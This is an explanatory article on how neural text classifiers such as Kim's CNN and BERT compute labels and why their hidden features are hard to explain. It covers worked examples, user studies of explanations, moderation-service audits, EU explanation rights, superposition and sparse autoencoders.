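# Explaining neural text classifiers: input words, layers and hidden features

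## How a neural text classifier turns a text into a label

A text classifier is a computer program that gives a text one label from a fixed set. Spam filters are a familiar example, and other classifiers sort news stories by subject, flag toxic comments, or mark product reviews as positive or negative. A neural text classifier does this with a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the constants in these steps, called weights, by adjusting them a little at a time until the network's labels mostly match those that people gave to a collection of example texts.

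People who build or use a neural text classifier often want to know why it gave a certain label. They can inspect its weights and the numbers it computes on the way from text to label, but most of those numbers have no evident meaning, and there is no written rule to look up. Research on explaining classifiers tries to interpret some of those numbers, or at least to identify which words in the text mattered. Understanding this research requires some knowledge of how a classifier computes a label, and in the smallest networks one can follow the computation by hand.

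### From words to numbers

*Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) traces a short review of an electronic product through a very small network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The customer wrote that the product "sucked", that it was not loud, that the lights didn't work, and that overall it was "a bad product".

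The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It splits this review into 22 tokens. "Didn't" becomes two tokens, "did" and "n't", and one word that isn't in the program's vocabulary becomes a placeholder for "unknown".

The classifier then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Jacovi and colleagues used 50 numbers per word. Words that occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar rows, which is not always what a classifier needs. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, started from ready-made embeddings in which the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good". After training on movie reviews adjusted the table, it was "terrible".

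### The one-layer CNN

Kim's one-layer convolutional neural network (CNN) is the simplest architecture in the literature on explaining text classifiers, and researchers still like it for that reason. It uses filters, which are blocks of weights a few words long that slide along the text. At each position, a filter multiplies every weight by the matching number in the word embeddings it covers and adds up the products, which gives a score for that run of words (an n-gram). If each word's embedding has 50 numbers, a three-word filter has 150 weights and scores 20 full windows in a 22-token review.

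Of these 20 scores the network keeps only the highest. This step is max-pooling. A further step, the ReLU, turns any negative result into zero. For filter $f_j$ the outcome is

$$p_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\max_i \langle u_i, f_j \rangle\big),$$

where $u_i$ stands for the embeddings of the window that starts at word $i$. Ten filters give ten numbers, however long the review was, and these ten numbers make up the pooled vector. Nothing else goes on to the next step. If a phrase comes second for every filter, it has no influence on the label at all.

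In the unhappy review, one filter scored "did n't work" highest, at 4.83, which is the sum of 1.21 for "did", 0.97 for "n't" and 2.65 for "work". Another filter scored "a bad product" highest, at 3.95. A third scored "work overall a" highest, at 3.59; "overall" contributed 4.05, and the two words around it lowered the score slightly. Max-pooling always passes on each filter's highest score, even when the text contains nothing much like what the filter usually responds to.

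Real classifiers of this kind are larger but have the same structure. Kim used windows of three, four and five words, with 100 filters for each size, which gives 300 pooled values.

### The output layer, with numbers

The last step is a linear output layer, which has one weight for each pair of pooled value and class, plus a constant for each class (the bias). For each class, the layer multiplies the pooled values by their weights and adds up the products and the bias to get a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

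Suppose the network had only the three filters just described, labelled A, B and C. The values below are real but rounded, and the output weights are invented.

| Unit and its best match | Value | Weight for "negative" | Adds to "negative" | Weight for "positive" | Adds to "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "did n't work" | 4.8 | 0.5 | 2.40 | −0.3 | −1.44 |
| B: "a bad product" | 4.0 | 0.3 | 1.20 | −0.2 | −0.80 |
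| C: "work overall a" | 3.6 | −0.4 | −1.44 | 0.5 | 1.80 |
| Bias | | | 0.00 | | 0.20 |
| **Logit** | | | **2.16** | | **−0.24** |

Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which gives 8.67 and 0.79, and divides each result by their total. The classifier labels the review negative with a probability of 92%. Setting A to zero (an ablation) changes the logits to −0.24 and 1.20, which lowers the probability of "negative" to 19% and flips the label.

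This part of the classifier is entirely open to inspection, because simple arithmetic shows how much each unit contributed to the decision. The table gives the exact weight of C in the decision, but it doesn't show what C stands for. C counts towards "positive", both in the real network and with the invented weights, and on this review it responded to "work overall a". Jacovi and colleagues traced a second, happy review through the same network, and there the same filter's best match was an unknown word followed by "fits perfectly". C may be a detector of praise that misfired on "overall", or it may respond to two unrelated things.

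Larger classifiers have the same split. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, divide any deep text classifier into a first part that turns the text into a vector $\mathbf{f}$ and a second part that computes $\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b})$. They argue that the second part becomes readable once somebody knows which patterns each number in $\mathbf{f}$ captures, but that is hard to find out.

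### The transformer

The other architecture that matters for explanation is the transformer. Its standard example for classification is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained at Google. BERT first learned to fill in missing words in 3.3 billion words of text from books and Wikipedia. Fine-tuning, a second and much shorter round of training on labelled texts, then makes it a classifier. On a standard set of movie-review sentences, the base version got 93.5% right, compared with 88.1% for Kim's best CNN.

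In BERT every token carries a hidden state, a vector that the network rewrites layer by layer. In the base version the vector has 768 coordinates and there are 12 layers. The state starts out as a sum of embeddings, one for the token and one for its position in the text (plus one that tells the first text from the second when the input is a pair). Each layer then adds two things to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

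The first addition comes from the attention heads, twelve per layer in BERT. For each token, a head computes weights over all the tokens in the text, then adds to the token's state a mixture of information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The second addition comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. It takes the state after attention, $h'_\ell$, expands it to a longer list of numbers (3,072 in BERT), applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to 768. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the heads as mainly moving information between positions and the MLPs as mainly transforming it. Their equation leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, so describing the process as pure addition is a slight simplification.

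In the unhappy review, a head can therefore bring information from "n't" into the hidden state at "work". It could do so even if the two were thirty words apart, which is too far for a three-word filter to span. A trained network may not handle negation this way, though. In *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) listed negation among the ways of combining words that nobody could yet explain in neural models.

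BERT puts an extra token, which corresponds to no word, in front of every text. After the last layer, the classifier computes the label from this token's hidden state alone, using an output layer like the one in the table but with 768 rows instead of three. For two classes, this adds 1,536 weights to the 110 million already there, and fine-tuning adjusts all of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) reports that this readout discards useful information in the other tokens and the earlier layers, and that a variant that pools over all of them classifies better, particularly on low-resource tasks.

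Since every component adds its output to the hidden state, the logits are also a sum, with one term per head, one per MLP and one for the original embedding. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain this for language models in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and it also applies to BERT, with the same caveat about normalisation. This structure makes transformers easier to decompose than their size suggests, but the size is still a problem. With the extra tokens BERT adds, the 22-token review produces about 18,000 numbers after each of the twelve layers, compared with ten in the pooled vector of the small CNN.

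Large language models can also classify text. They are transformers that produce text one token at a time, so their output layer has a row for every entry in the vocabulary. A user can ask such a model whether a review is positive and take the next word as the label, or a developer can fine-tune it on labelled examples. Smaller classifiers are still used, mostly because they cost less. Roitman estimates that a language model takes half a second to five seconds to answer, compared with 10 to 70 milliseconds for a specialised model, and costs 40 to 400 times as much per decision. These figures are rough and depend heavily on hardware and model size.

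### Three things called a "feature"

The word "feature" has several meanings in this field. Kim uses it for each pooled value, as do Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, whose CNN has 30 "features". In work that scores the words of a text by their importance, the features are the words. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of hidden states, usually a direction, that correlates with a concept and affects how the model responds to it. A claim that a classifier "relies on five features" could therefore refer to pooled values, words or geometric structures.

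An *input feature* is a piece of the text, such as the token "bad". A *hidden unit* is one number in a layer's output, such as filter C's pooled value or one of BERT's 768 coordinates. A *learned feature* is a pattern that the model represents inside a layer, often as a direction spread over many hidden units. To measure the activation along a direction, one takes a weighted sum of the units' values. The weights are fixed in advance and might be large for unit 12, small for unit 300 and negative for unit 511.

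In a small CNN, each hidden unit could plausibly represent one learned feature. This is less plausible in a transformer, because a layer may store more learned features than it has units (superposition). Someone who inspects a single unit may then see a mix of many features.

### Local and global, faithful and plausible

A *local* explanation, such as the list of phrases that each filter picked from the unhappy review, concerns one prediction. A *global* explanation concerns the model's behaviour over many texts. It might describe everything filter C responds to across a collection of reviews. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes a more ambitious global form, in which a simple stand-in, such as a decision tree or a set of rules, imitates the whole classifier and people read the stand-in instead. Local explanations do not by themselves add up to a global one.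 Knowing that C matched "work overall a" in the unhappy review would not have let anyone guess that it would match "fits perfectly" in another.

The second distinction is between two measures of an explanation's quality. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use *plausibility* for how convincing an explanation is to people and *faithfulness* for how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the others, and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier reached its predictions.

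The unhappy review is a milder case. Highlighting "bad" and "did n't work" would satisfy a reader. A complete explanation would also show that "overall" pushed the score towards "positive", which looks like a mistake in the explanation but is what the network computed. Jacovi and colleagues leave "work overall a" out of their displayed explanation because its score falls below their cut-off for an informative match. This makes the explanation shorter and more readable, but slightly less faithful.

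Some loss of this sort is unavoidable, since an explanation as detailed as the model would be as hard to understand as the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, but they leave open how to measure it. They warn most strongly about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it, may be worse off than with no account.

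### Two kinds of black box

People call neural classifiers "black boxes" in two senses. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) distinguishes models that are proprietary, so outsiders have no access to them, from models that are functions too complicated for any human to comprehend. Deep networks tend to be black boxes in the second sense, even when nothing about them is secret. The ten-filter CNN has only about 1,500 weights, leaving aside the embedding table, but reading all of them would not be enough to work out what filter C is for.

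The available methods depend on access to the model. If the owner withholds access, an outsider can only change the text and see how the label changes. A researcher who has the weights can also read the hidden states, switch units off and trace contributions as in the table above. A company that fine-tunes BERT has the weights, so its only problem is comprehension. Its customers, who send in texts and get back labels, also lack access.

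## Deciding what the explanation is for: trust, appeal or repair

A classifier for toxic comments gave "Politician-1 is an awesome man" a 17% probability of being toxic and "Politician-1 is an intellectual" 89%, though both sentences are harmless. The classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it, and its output didn't show what had gone wrong. *Trusting deep learning natural-language models via local and global explanations* (Ventura, Greco and colleagues, 2022) uses the pair, with the politician's surname replaced, to show why people want explanations.

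What makes an explanation good depends on who needs it. If a website deletes the second comment, its author wants to know what in it caused the deletion, so they can dispute it. An auditor cares less about one sentence than about whether the classifier penalises other harmless words, or other people's names. The developer needs a cause they can remove. If "intellectual" occurred mostly in sarcastic insults in the training comments, for example, different training examples might help. A moderator with hundreds of comments to review only wants to know whether to believe the 89%.

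| Purpose | Explanation needed | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on a label | Reasons for one prediction, quick to read | People accept right labels and reject wrong ones |
| Appealing a decision | The true reasons for one prediction, and what would have changed it | Reviewers overturn the wrong decisions |
| Auditing | General rules the model follows | The rules predict its labels on new texts |
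| Repairing | The cause of an error | Removing the cause fixes similar errors and adds no new ones |

Appeals, audits and repairs all need a faithful explanation. A developer can't repair a classifier by removing a cue it never used. For the moderator, faithfulness matters only as far as it leads to better decisions. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore adds utility as a third quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility. Utility is how far an explanation helps people achieve their goals.

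Asking people whether they like an explanation doesn't measure how useful it is. *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) compared explanation methods and found that people considered global explanations more satisfying and trustworthy than local ones, but less practical. Ventura and colleagues collected 4,320 ratings from 108 people and found that their scores for the influence of words and phrases correlated strongly with human judgement. That correlation is evidence that the scores are plausible, but a developer couldn't determine from it whether they had found the cause of the 89%.

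### What opacity costs

Many websites buy their moderation from a service that scores texts for hate speech and similar categories. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five such services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's sister company Jigsaw. In 2024 they sent about five million queries, using four collections in which half the texts were hateful. Only Amazon disclosed what type of model it used.

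Google's service labeled 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people "toxic". Half of the texts were harmless, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200. Jigsaw's Perspective API, by contrast, missed 75% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written hate speech that avoids slurs, and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. The audit found that the services too often flagged slurs that a group has reclaimed for itself and posts that argue against hate speech. These error rates come from test collections, not from a live website, where hateful posts are a much smaller share of the total.

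The same wrong decision can have different causes. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on words for groups of people, such as "black", and a model that does this probably needs retraining. But some of the errors may come from the threshold, the score above which a text counts as hateful. On ToxiGen, Perspective gave a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. It could therefore distinguish many hateful texts from harmless ones, but the threshold was too high to catch them. A website could correct that by lowering the threshold, without any explanation of the model's interior. Its users see only that a post has disappeared or that abuse has stayed up, so they can't tell which fault is responsible.

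Leaving all the decisions to a classifier doesn't work well either. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) ranked tweets in several languages by a classifier's hate score. Even among the top 0.5%, an average of 38% contained profanity or aggression but no attack on a protected group. In every language, full automation would have removed a lot of harmless content or left a substantial share of the hate in place. The alternative is for people to check what the classifier flags, and explanations are supposed to help them do this better.

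### Whether explanations help people judge texts

Explanations seemed to help people in early experiments, but the classifier alone was more accurate than people using it. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone recognised 51% correctly, barely better than guessing. People with a classifier's help and explanations got 75%, and the classifier alone got 87%. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern throughout the earlier work and set up a fairer test, in which the person and the classifier were about equally accurate.

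Their participants judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, with about 100 people in each version of the experiment. The classifier was right on 84% of the reviews, and people alone on 82%. People who saw the classifier's label and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the label reached 88%. Explanations brought no significant gain on book reviews or law-school admission questions either. Highlighting evidence for both labels didn't help, and neither did highlights that one of the researchers had chosen.

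Two opposite effects cancelled out in the averages. On the beer reviews and the admission questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the machine was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they agreed with it more in both cases. On the book reviews, however, people's accuracy on the machine's errors rose by about 5%, possibly because most of these errors were obvious to them anyway.

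The confidence score was also hard to improve on as a guide to which reviews needed careful reading. Of the classifier's eight errors on the beer reviews, seven were among the 25 reviews, half the total, where it was least confident.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give a more general reason to expect small gains. Let $X$ be the text, $\hat{Y}$ the predicted label and $Z$ the explanation, and let $R$ be the average score of an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how texts relate to their true labels. A program computes $Z$ from $X$ and $\hat{Y}$, so $Z$ can't contain any information that they lack:

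$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}.$$

An explanation can therefore help only people who miss something in the text. Most people miss very little when judging whether a review is positive. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data on beer and book reviews and estimated the effect of explanations on accuracy at between −2 and +1 percentage points.

Fake hotel reviews leave much more room for improvement, and the same analysis found gains there. Highlighting the words that influenced the classifier added 10 points to accuracy, showing similar reviews added 8, and highlighting random words added 7. The uncertainty ranges for real and random highlights overlap (7 to 13 points and 3 to 10), so it isn't clear that the real ones were better. Jacovi and Goldberg had only imagined meaningless highlights helping people make better decisions, and this result suggests that it can happen. A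 rise in accuracy is therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

An auditor wants to learn a fact about the model, which the ideal reasoner can't work out from a review. Guo and colleagues tested this case too, training one transformer on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. A judge then had to say which kind of model had produced a given result, with or without a list of the learned features that mattered most. Showing one or two features made no difference, but showing five raised accuracy by 4 points. The judge was a language model standing in for a person, so this is only weak evidence about human auditors.

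Some explanations seem to help people resist a wrong label. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 363 people to sort emails into legitimate and fraudulent. Their classifier first checks an email for six recognisable properties, such as time pressure or a request to reply, and computes the label from those alone. Unaided, people got 76% right. With the label they got 81%, and with the label and the six properties 83%, which was not a significant improvement over the label alone. But when the classifier was wrong, people who saw the properties were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. This difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and each person saw only two such emails, so the result needs repeating. It is plausible, though, that someone who reads "time pressure: yes"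 beside a relaxed email will notice the mistake, whereas a few highlighted words would give them less to check.

Explanations in fluent prose have a worse record:

- Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, had 124 people classify the political leaning of news articles before and after seeing GPT-4's label and reasons. People became more confident whether or not the label was reliable. Detailed explanations came with about three times the odds of changing one's answer that brief ones did. The reference labels described the publisher and not the article, so it's hard to say how many of these changes were mistakes.
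- In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions with a language model's help. An explanation raised their accuracy from 67% to 78% when the model's answer was right, and lowered it to 17% when the answer was wrong.
- Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people a machine's verdicts on factual claims. Explanations had no significant effect on how often people accepted the verdicts, right or wrong. They did affect how much people read. Without an explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one.

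The explanations in these experiments were not designed to improve decisions. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) aimed to produce ones that were. People had to say whether a short post came from a human or an AI, helped only by a list of things to look for, with no verdict. The researchers first collected 21,000 decisions from people who had seen lists by ordinary language models, and trained a small network to predict how people would respond to a given list. They then used this network to reward a language model for writing lists that were predicted to lead to correct answers. In a separate experiment, people without a list scored 50%, the same as guessing. Lists from five ordinary methods, including training on which explanations people preferred, brought them to between 51% and 55%, and the new lists brought them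 to 64%.

That is a larger gain than most in this literature, but it's doubtful that the lists that produced it count as explanations. For AI-written posts, 81% of the new lists pointed out features that suggest AI authorship, compared with fewer than 40% of the ordinary lists. The language model may largely have learned to produce lists that suggest its own verdict. Such lists help someone who has to sort posts, but not a student who wants to know why a detector flagged an essay.

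Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with an AI's help, which found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions overall. The exceptions are tasks that people do badly alone, and perhaps explanations that people can check against the text. When a moderation tool includes explanations, moderators' accuracy on the cases the classifier gets wrong is worth measuring separately, because a rise in overall agreement with the classifier can be mistaken for success.

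### When testing may be enough

If explanations so rarely improve decisions, it may be better to do without them and measure how often the classifier fails. The user of a spam filter mainly needs to know how many real messages it loses. Confidence scores helped Bansal and colleagues' participants as much as highlighted words did. Hartmann and colleagues found serious faults in five commercial services without seeing any hidden states.

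Behavioural tests give more detail than an overall error rate. In 2020 Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a method for writing such tests systematically. Some of its tests are simple cases that any competent model should get right, such as a plainly negative sentence. Others change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a person's name, and check that the label stays the same. A third type makes a change that should move the score in a known direction. Hartmann and colleagues used the second type when they replaced words for one group with words for another in otherwise identical sentences. HateCheck, a collection of tests for hate-speech detectors, covers cases such as negation, reclaimed slurs and replies that quote abuse in order to condemn it.

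A test can only find failures that somebody thought to look for. On HateCheck, Perspective showed fewer faults than freely available models and no systematic bias against particular groups. But HateCheck didn't cover implicit hate speech, which demeans a group through stereotypes, irony or coded language. Perspective later missed three quarters of the hateful examples in ToxiGen, much of which consists of such speech. Test sentences also differ from ordinary posts. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a comparison of fast models for moderation, warns that good results on HateCheck's purpose-written examples need to be confirmed on everyday traffic.

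Nobody would have written a test for "intellectual" in advance, because there are too many harmless words to try each one in every context. But once an explanation singles out the word in one strange prediction, a tester can try it in a hundred other sentences. If the classifier reacts to the word there too, the tests have confirmed the explanation, and if it doesn't, the tester has wasted little effort. An explanation used this way only has to be right often enough to be worth following up.

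The view that testing is enough is harder to defend for appeals. If a service is right 95% of the time, someone whose post was deleted still doesn't know whether that decision was among the 5% that are wrong. A human reviewer could settle the question by reading the post, without any explanation of the classifier. But a machine's reasons can't replace that review unless someone has checked them. *To Jev or Not?* makes this point about models that break a decision into smaller questions and combine the answers by a fixed rule. People can inspect the rule, but without human labels for the smaller questions, nobody knows whether the answers are correct, so they shouldn't serve as verified reasons for a sanction.

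### What European law requires

European Union law gives people some rights to an explanation, mostly of individual decisions. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, mainly those made without human involvement that have legal or similarly serious effects. The automatic rejection of a job application could qualify.

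The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could help to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must submit that information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

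Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which is closer to everyday text classification, normally requires a hosting service to give a statement of reasons when it removes or restricts a user's post as illegal or against its rules. The statement must identify the rule, explain why the post breaks it, and disclose any automation used in the decision. A moderation service that returns only a score of 0.89 doesn't supply most of this information.

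Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a decision relies on certain high-risk systems, such as software that filters job applications, and seriously affects someone. That person can ask the organisation using the system what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Under the act as adopted in 2024, the article applies from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, so anyone who wants to invoke the article should check the current text.

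None of these provisions requires an account of hidden layers, and under the court's reasoning a printout of hidden states would probably fail as an explanation. A company may still have a legal reason to look inside its model, because the court asked for the principles *actually* applied. If the company doesn't know what its classifier responds to, it can't be sure that the reasons it gives are the real ones.

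## Why hidden features and layers are rarely explained

Plenty of software scores a text classifier's input words, but much less explains its hidden features or layers. The size of this gap depends on whether one counts research papers or methods in use, and on whether one counts text classifiers separately from other models.

### How wide the gap is

*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 50 papers from seven years of the main conferences on language processing. It deliberately left out work on understanding a model's general behaviour, so it could not have found many papers of that kind. Of the 50 papers, 46 explained single predictions and four explained a model as a whole. The main technique in 29 papers was scoring the importance of features, usually words.

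Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, searched more broadly, using a language model to find and sort 2,009 relevant papers from 2015 to 2024. About two-thirds of the language-processing papers explained how a model's input leads to its output. About 12% used probing, which trains a small classifier on hidden states to test what information they hold. Another 12% or so used mechanistic interpretability, which aims to work out what a network's internal parts do. Only 2% explained predictions through concepts, meaning ideas more general than single words.

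The newest counts look very different. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also used a language model to sort papers, and asked 34 researchers and practitioners which methods they had used in a recent project.

| Group | Attribution (scoring inputs) | Concepts, including sparse autoencoders | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 617 papers at three machine-learning conferences, mostly 2023–24 | 18% | 31% | 19% |
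| 108 papers at ACL 2025, a leading language-processing conference | 9% | 25% | 27% |
| 34 people who use explanation methods | 71% | 29% | 12% |

The categories overlap, and many of the 617 papers are about images. Even so, work on internal mechanisms outnumbered work on attribution by three to one at ACL, so researchers no longer neglect the inside of language models. Attribution was still far ahead among the people surveyed, but that sample is small and about 70% of the respondents worked at universities, so it is weak evidence about ordinary companies.

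Less of the new work is about text classifiers. One popular tool for finding hidden features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few learned features from a large dictionary. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, wrote that nobody had explored SAEs extensively for sentence classification, and they knew of no thorough comparison between SAEs and older ways of finding concepts. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, noted that tools for viewing concepts had mostly been built for image models and text generators.

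The hidden features and layers of text classifiers are still rarely explained, though this has recently begun to change. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), including their use in classification. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to classifiers that recognise machine-written text.

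### Words can't be adjusted like pixels

Researchers can see what a filter in an image classifier responds to by starting from random pixels and repeatedly adjusting each one slightly to raise the filter's output, until stripes or fur appear. Words can't be adjusted slightly, so a program has to adjust a text's embeddings instead, and the resulting lists of numbers don't correspond to any words. Replacing them with the nearest real words is risky because words with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings. In Kim's pretrained embeddings, for example, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good".

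In a one-layer CNN, each filter's score is a sum with one term per word, so a program can find the highest-scoring phrase by looking up the best word for each position separately, although the result may be a phrase that nobody would write. In a transformer, the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so the program would have to search combinations of words, and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token phrases.

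In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) adapted an image method by fading words instead of changing them. A second network assigns each token a number and multiplies the token's embedding by it, which shrinks the embedding but keeps its direction. They tested this on a classifier of genetic sequences. The method shows which parts of the input matter but doesn't explain the hidden features.

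The discreteness of words therefore rules out one good technique, but researchers can still explain hidden features by collecting the real texts to which a unit or feature responds most strongly and looking for what those texts have in common.

Those texts can be hard to interpret because single tokens are often too small to express a concept, whereas a highlighted patch of a photograph is immediately recognisable as an ear or a wheel. Kerrigan and colleagues found a feature in a news classifier that responds to sports statistics, which a lone "3" or "for" would not have revealed. Sun describes methods that address this by scoring pairs and groups of tokens.

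Longer snippets help, but a hidden state can also depend on words outside the snippet. The feature may respond differently when someone tests the snippet alone, which makes it hard to check a guess about what the feature means. This is mostly a problem of presentation, and showing the whole text would solve part of it.

### Several meanings in one unit

Early on, researchers tried the simplest way to explain a layer, which is to name its units one at a time. Le Bail and colleagues report that the results were mixed because many units are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns. Filter C may be one of them, since it matched both "work overall a" and "fits perfectly".

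The usual explanation is superposition. A layer can store more features than it has units if their directions overlap a little. Suppose a layer with only two units has to represent three features of a review: complaints, praise and mentions of price. It can give each feature an arrow of length one, at 120 degrees to the other two:

$$\text{complaint}=(1,\,0),\quad \text{praise}=(-0.5,\,0.87),\quad \text{price}=(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

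The hidden state is the sum of the arrows for the features present in the review. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies the hidden state by that feature's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. If the review contains only a complaint, the readout for praise is $1\times(-0.5)+0\times 0.87=-0.5$ rather than 0.

| Present in the review | Hidden state | Complaint readout | Praise readout | Price readout |
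|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Complaint and praise | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature present, the interference is harmless because a ReLU turns both negative readouts into zero, leaving the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. With two features present, each is read at half strength. With all three, the arrows cancel, and the layer represents the review the same way as one that contains none of them.

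How much this interference matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three features appears in 1% of reviews, independently of the others, two or more appear together in about three reviews out of 10,000, or 1% of the reviews that contain any of them. If each appeared in half of all reviews, that share would be 57%. A layer that reserved one of its two units for complaints and the other for praise would avoid these errors, but it could not represent price. When features are rare, representing all three is worth the occasional interference.

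Representing three features with only two units makes the individual units unreadable. The first unit has the value −0.5 when a review contains praise, and also when it mentions price. It has the value 0.5 when a complaint comes with either praise or a mention of price. No single name fits this behaviour, and rotating the three directions wouldn't help, because they can't each have their own axis when there are only two.

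In BERT's 768 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.04, compared with 0.5 in the smaller example. A layer of that size could therefore hold far more than 768 features with only slight interference between any two.

Units can be polysemantic even when a layer has enough of them to give each feature its own. If the two-unit layer stored just two features along its diagonals, the features wouldn't interfere with each other, but both units would respond to both features. This arrangement wouldn't make the classifier less accurate, so training does little to prevent it.

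Superposition is an obstacle in principle to naming units one by one, but it doesn't rule out finding the directions that represent features, which SAEs attempt to do. It is unclear how much superposition a classifier needs. Choosing between four news topics requires fewer features than writing English, and Le Bail and colleagues assume that most classification tasks involve fewer relevant concepts than an SAE can represent. But after fine-tuning, BERT's layers presumably still hold much of what it learned in pretraining.

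### Duplicate evidence and no answer key

We can switch off a unit and see whether the label changes without knowing what the unit means, but this test works badly when several units carry the same evidence. Suppose two units both detect complaints, and each raises the logit for "negative" by 3 relative to "positive". If nothing else favours either label, the probability of "negative" is 99.8%. With either unit off, it is still 95%, so someone testing one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters much. With both off, it falls to 50%.

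Real texts often contain such duplicates, like "did n't work" and "a bad product" in the unhappy review. Replacing units with learned features doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Le Bail and colleagues found that some SAE features responded to a very large share of their texts and were strongly correlated with each other. In transformers, removing a single attention head also often does little harm.

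Averaging over all texts can also make an important feature look unimportant. If a feature is active in one text out of 100, and switching it off changes the label in half of those texts, only 0.5% of labels change overall. Le Bail and colleagues therefore measure the effect both over all texts and over only the texts in which the feature is active.

When units duplicate each other, a researcher can still test them by switching them off in groups, but there are many groups to test. One BERT layer has 294,528 pairs of coordinates, and far more groups of three or more.

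A harder problem is that nobody designed the features in a trained network, so no specification lists their meanings. Le Bail and colleagues named one feature in a news classifier "Cybersecurity-Spam". To test the name's precision, one can read the texts that activate the feature and count how many fit the name. Testing its recall would require labels identifying every text in the collection that concerns cybersecurity or spam, including those that don't activate the feature. Such labels don't exist for arbitrary concepts, so Le Bail and colleagues concentrated on precision.

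They measured it by using a separate neural network to compute how similar the activating texts are to one another. This is cheaper and easier to repeat than asking people, but a group of similar texts may still have the wrong name, and the similarity scores come from another model that is itself hard to interpret.

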